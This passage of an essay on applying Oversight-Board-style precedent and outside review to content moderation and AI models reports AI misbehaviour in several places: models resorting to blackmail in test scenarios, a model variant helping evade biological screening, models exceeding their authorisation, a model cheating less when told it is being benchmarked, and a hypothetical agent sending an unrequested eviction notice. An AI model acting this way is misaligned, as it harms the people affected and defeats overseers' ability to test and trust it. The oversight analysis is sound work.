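The same subtraction suggests that the change did harm by adding 5 points of error for naked people posed as statues. The rate at which the site leaves them up rose by 6 points, compared with 1 point for other forbidden nudity.

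Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the two categories would have changed by the same amount without the ruling, which the evaluator can check by testing both for several months before it. Chance also affects the estimate of 17 points. If each figure came from a separate random sample of 1,000, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way. Using the same pictures twice usually narrows the margin.

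To see whether the effect lasts, the evaluator should repeat the test after ten weeks and whenever the site replaces its classifier, adding some newly uploaded pictures each time. The site must not train its software on the test pictures.

The test can't show whether the site had already planned the change. Checking that would require the site's internal records. The test also can't separate the effect of a precedent from that of a recommendation published on the same day. The Oversight Board could make it possible to separate the two by sometimes publishing its ruling first and its recommendations three months later. If decisions in parallel cases improved in the meantime, the ruling would be the more likely cause.

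A comparison category would also have improved the "shaheed" measurement. If posts containing another Arabic word common in war news, but never subject to Meta's ban, had risen by 15 per cent over the same months, only 4.5 percentage points of the 19.5 per cent increase could be attributed to the new policy.

### What outsiders can check

To run this test on Meta, an outsider would need a random sample of posts that Meta removed and posts that it left up in each category, with the date of each decision, the version of the software that made it, and whether Meta later reversed it. Alternatively, the Board could keep a sealed set of test posts and have Meta run them through its current system. This would reveal much less about users, but Meta would have to cooperate every time.

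The Meta Content Library provides only part of this. Approved researchers can search public posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads and see how many views each had. Meta says it expanded access in the second half of 2025. But researchers can't search for posts that Meta has removed. They can repeat a search to see which posts have vanished or returned, as the Board did with the Iranian slogan, but they can't tell whether Meta or the user was responsible.

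The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to submit a statement of reasons for most removals to a public database and to say whether they used automation. The database doesn't include the posts, and its categories are too broad to identify posts about statues or posts containing a particular slogan. Meta also publishes figures on account restrictions in each EU country, with the reasons for them, and counts this as completing part of a recommendation the Board made in the Trump case.

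Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request data that platforms don't publish, if they are studying systemic risks in the EU. Those risks include harm to freedom of expression, so a study of wrongful removals should qualify. This is the most promising way to run the test, though a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens its security or trade secrets. The limit to EU risks would also make it harder to study a ruling about a slogan in Iran or a cartoon in Colombia.

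The Act also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can inspect internal systems that researchers never see, but they check whether the platform meets its obligations under the Act, which don't include applying the Oversight Board's rulings to parallel cases.

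## Rulings for general-purpose AI models

A moderation system makes a narrow decision about one post, and a reviewer who disagrees can order the opposite result. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, explain a diagnosis or, as an agent, send emails and change files through the user's accounts. A reviewer can't simply reverse divorce advice that was too cautious, because hundreds of different answers might have been better.

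A review body would also struggle to find cases. Conversations with a model are private, and when a model refuses a request, the user usually has no formal decision to appeal. An agent may harm someone other than its user, and that person may not know that software was involved.

One general-purpose model serves very many people, and its developer trains it to follow a written document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out in 80 pages the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, Claude. OpenAI's equivalent for its GPT models is the Model Spec. A review body would therefore have a text to interpret and a single developer to persuade.

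### Where the written rules run out

Principles of this kind leave a lot open to interpretation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 one-sentence rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open-weight models whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

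A threshold of one dissent among five models is easy to meet. If each model independently gave the usual answer 87 per cent of the time, all five would agree only half the time. Today's leading models may also be more consistent than these five. The disagreement still matters because developers use models as judges during training. In constitutional AI, the method Anthropic introduced, a model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the developer trains on its choices. If the principle is vague, the developer trains on whichever interpretation the judging model applies.

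He and colleagues found that the five models generally agreed more when they all got the same instruction on how to interpret a rule, such as reading it narrowly. Courts also use precedent to settle ambiguities. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), current methods of alignment (making AI behave as people intend) generally lack robust tools of this kind.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares precedent to training data because judges and models both extrapolate from past examples. The comparison is useful, but a judge can be asked to reconcile a decision with a particular precedent, while a training example only shifts a model's tendencies. Ordinary training doesn't check later answers against that example.

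### Repositories of decided cases

In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) made an early proposal for giving models something like case law. They collected 33 questions that people might ask an AI about the law, many of them from a Reddit forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed what kind of reply suited each question, from a refusal to a detailed answer, and which facts affected their choice. For a mobile games company's question about its legal strategy, the relevant facts included whether children played the games and whether advertisers collected data.

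GPT-4 then wrote variations on a question by changing one of these facts. In the last step of the plan, members of the public rate possible replies and correct unrealistic variations.

A single ruling rarely shows which facts mattered. A small review body that also decided three variations on the case would show engineers much more about the limits of its reasoning. Feng and colleagues did not test whether the process they described improves a model's behaviour, but two of them, Chen and Zhang, ran the earlier experiment in which past cases guided decisions better than written guidelines.

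*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disputed cases to rewrite the rules. For example, a person might tell an AI that a message was wrongly flagged because it was professional criticism. The AI revises the definition and checks it for conflicts with other rules, and the person approves the result. Software then regenerates the classification prompts, labelling guidelines and tests from the new text. This spreads a correction quickly, but unless someone records the original case, later readers won't know why the definition changed.

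### Who would decide the cases?

Soon after Anthropic published the constitution, Oversight Board member Nossel called for outside review in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She objected that the document gives Claude instructions but gives its users no rights, appeals or remedies. She wants users to be able to contest harmful answers and unexplained refusals, and an independent body to publish reasoned decisions. If Claude declines to answer a political question, for example, she thinks it should say why and whether a less restrictive answer was possible. Her views are not necessarily the Board's.

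An outside panel would need a standard that the company can't rewrite after losing a case, such as the international human rights law that the Board uses. The 2023 version of Claude's constitution referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the 2026 version doesn't, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). A panel that applied only the current text would enforce values that Anthropic chose and can change.

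*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by two more Board members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), sets out minimum conditions for such a body, including irrevocable funding, fixed terms, and binding decisions kept separate from advice. In *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, urged every platform to accept some form of independent oversight. In its five-year report, the Board describes itself as well placed to partner with other companies. The Board has an interest in finding new clients while Meta is cutting its funding, though that doesn't make the proposals wrong.

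No AI company appears to have agreed to binding outside rulings on how its model should behave. LawAI, a research institute, has noted that no external, independent adjudicator resolves conflicts over the meaning of AI constitutions. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. The trust can influence who runs Anthropic, but it doesn't rule on disputes about Claude. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the trust for keeping its governing agreement secret and leaving shareholders with poorly understood powers to override it.

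*Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff inside each AI developer. Users would flag a response with a button, AI would sort the complaints, and the court would choose a few hard cases and invite the public to comment on them. The developer would use the court's published opinions to train its next model, and the current model could consult them in the meantime.

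Darmon and Reed argue that the court has to be internal because its rulings must change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also blame the Oversight Board's weakness partly on the clause that limits its rulings to identical content. An internal court would probably affect the model more than an outside panel would. But like the patent office's director, the developer would control both the people who set the precedents and the system that follows them, so users could rely on the court least when their interests conflicted with the developer's.

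An outside panel could also bind a developer without changing the model's weights itself. It could write the ruling and a test of whether the model follows it, and leave the training to the company's engineers.

### Teaching a model the reasons

In some ways a model should be easier to steer than a court system, since one update reaches every copy and the model can learn from the panel's reasons. How much a ruling affects other cases depends on how well the model generalises from the ruling and those reasons.

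Anthropic's experiments suggest that training examples work much better when they include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. The model did so 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

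The researchers got the same improvement from conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice, although these hardly resembled the test. This took only 3 million tokens (chunks of text, each about three-quarters of an English word). Most of the improvement came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

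These results suggest that a review panel should explain its rulings at length, and they resemble the finding that trial judges responded to an appeals court's rule rather than to whether it had reversed a colleague. But Darmon and Reed hope that very few examples will be enough, and 3 million tokens is more than a small panel writes. Fifty opinions of 10,000 words would come to about 670,000 tokens. The developer could generate variations to make up the difference, but then most of the training text would be the developer's elaboration of the rulings.

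Models trained on the same examples can also adopt different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before giving them the usual examples of good behaviour. The values the models adopted could depend on which specification the documents discussed. A ruling might therefore affect the next model differently if the company had revised its constitution in the meantime.

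### New versions every few weeks

A developer may replace a model before a review body finishes a case about it. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September. OpenAI then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October, the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A panel that took a case about GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and needed the Oversight Board's full ninety days would have ruled on 2 December, fifteen days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

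A new version of a model can lose behaviour that the old one had. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. It turned off the separate filters that OpenAI runs alongside the model and asked the model for help evading biological screening. GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests under similar conditions, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

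After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The assessment took less than three weeks, so outsiders with a suitable test can detect that a model has lost a behaviour even on a tight release schedule.

OpenAI also built a test from one of its own incidents, which involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The test measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A review body could build a test from a ruling in the same way.

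### Private use and recognised tests

The cases that reach a panel may not resemble what most users experience. People are likely to report a refusal that annoys them, but few will report flattering advice they enjoyed and followed, because people rarely appeal errors that seem to be in their favour, as with wrongful benefit payments. Random samples of private conversations would help, but they require the developer's cooperation and a way to protect users.

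A panel can avoid using private conversations by writing its own scenarios, but the model may recognise these as tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat by taking a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the results tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment. If they hold up, a panel that relied on obvious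 tests could underestimate how common a fault is by a factor of almost five.

### Broad values in place of detailed rules

A review body also needs a stable text. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It retired much of its detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says it wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), which cites Reuters.

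Decided cases are more useful as illustrations under a text like this, because the values often conflict. If a user tells an agent to send an angry email, faithfulness is a reason to send it, but care is a reason to suggest a pause. The new Spec lets the model point out that the user may regret it, but leaves the decision to the user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. A review body could supply better examples by picking hard cases.

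But broad values also make those cases less binding. Almost any new conversation differs from a decided one in some way relevant to "care", so a model or its developer can easily conclude that the precedent doesn't apply. A ruling that rests on a specific rule can also lose its basis when the company changes the rule.

This update probably removed little that a panel would have ruled on, since the retired guidance was mostly about style. Mowshowitz found that the absolute limits had not changed and the ranking of instructions was fundamentally the same. However, OpenAI weakened one principle by moving the duty to control and communicate side effects to a level that users can override. If a panel had ruled that agents must always limit their side effects, this change could have made the ruling optional, although the practical effect may be small.

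A test with fixed right answers can restore some of the binding force, because it still applies after the company rewords its principles.

### From an eviction notice to a release test

In a hypothetical case, a property manager tells an AI agent to "chase the overdue rents". The agent emails polite reminders to eleven tenants but sends a formal eviction notice to a twelfth, who is three months behind. The manager, who never asked for the notice, withdraws it and complains to an outside panel. The developer has agreed by contract to follow the panel's rulings.

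The panel's staff first check whether the case is typical of others. They find 140 complaints about agents taking formal steps that nobody requested, such as cancelling an insurance policy. They also examine 2,000 random sessions from customers who have agreed to share them, and find six similar steps, a rate of 0.3 per cent. If agents run a million sessions a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 unrequested steps daily. The panel takes the eviction case because its facts are the clearest.

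It rules that an instruction to pursue a goal does not authorise a step that changes someone else's legal position and is hard to undo. The agent must ask first unless the user has specified the step. The panel then decides three variations:

- The agent may send an ordinary reminder without asking.
- It may send the eviction notice if the manager wrote "serve notice on anyone three months behind".
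- It must ask before ending a tenant's parking contract.

The developer adds the case to its specification and trains the model on the opinion and on varied conversations that explain the reasoning. The panel writes a regression test, which checks that a new version still does what an earlier one learned to do. The panel keeps the test scenarios secret from the developer's training team because a published test could soon become useless. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to their test improved the test score without improving behaviour on a wider set of measures.

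The test has 300 parallel cases, 200 near misses in which the user has already authorised the step, and 500 ordinary office tasks. A version can be released only if it stays within all three limits.

| Scenarios | What counts as a failure | Limit | Before the ruling | First version after it | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel cases | Acts without asking | 2% | 31% | 1% | 9% |
| Near misses | Asks needlessly | 5% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
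| Ordinary tasks | Does the task wrongly | 6% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The first version after the ruling passes the test. The next version is better at ordinary tasks but acts without asking in 27 of the 300 parallel cases, so the developer has to fix it before release. The near misses also matter, because a model that always asked permission would pass every parallel case but be useless as an agent.

Grading is easy here because the agent's log shows whether the notice went out before the user agreed. Other rulings would need a person or another model to judge the response. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that model judges can be inconsistent when they apply many rules, although training can substantially reduce this. The panel should therefore check a sample of the model's grades by hand.

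A pass doesn't prove that the model follows the ruling in real use. Even with no failures in 300 parallel cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 1 per cent. It could be much higher if the model can tell when it is being tested. If the model recognised 80 per cent of the scenarios as tests and always asked first in those, a true failure rate of 10 per cent would be measured as 2 per cent, which is within the limit.

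To check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the panel can run each scenario with and without a line stating that it is a test. A large difference in behaviour would be a warning, but the lack of one would be only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests. It would be better for the panel to check another 2,000 real sessions one month after release. If none contained unrequested steps, that would suggest the rate had fallen from about 0.3 per cent to below about 0.15 per cent. The panel would need a larger sample to show a bigger drop.

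The contract also has to say who can change the test. A developer that releases a model every few weeks loses money when one fails the test, and will be tempted to raise the 2 per cent limit or declare the ruling out of date. It should need the panel's agreement to do either.
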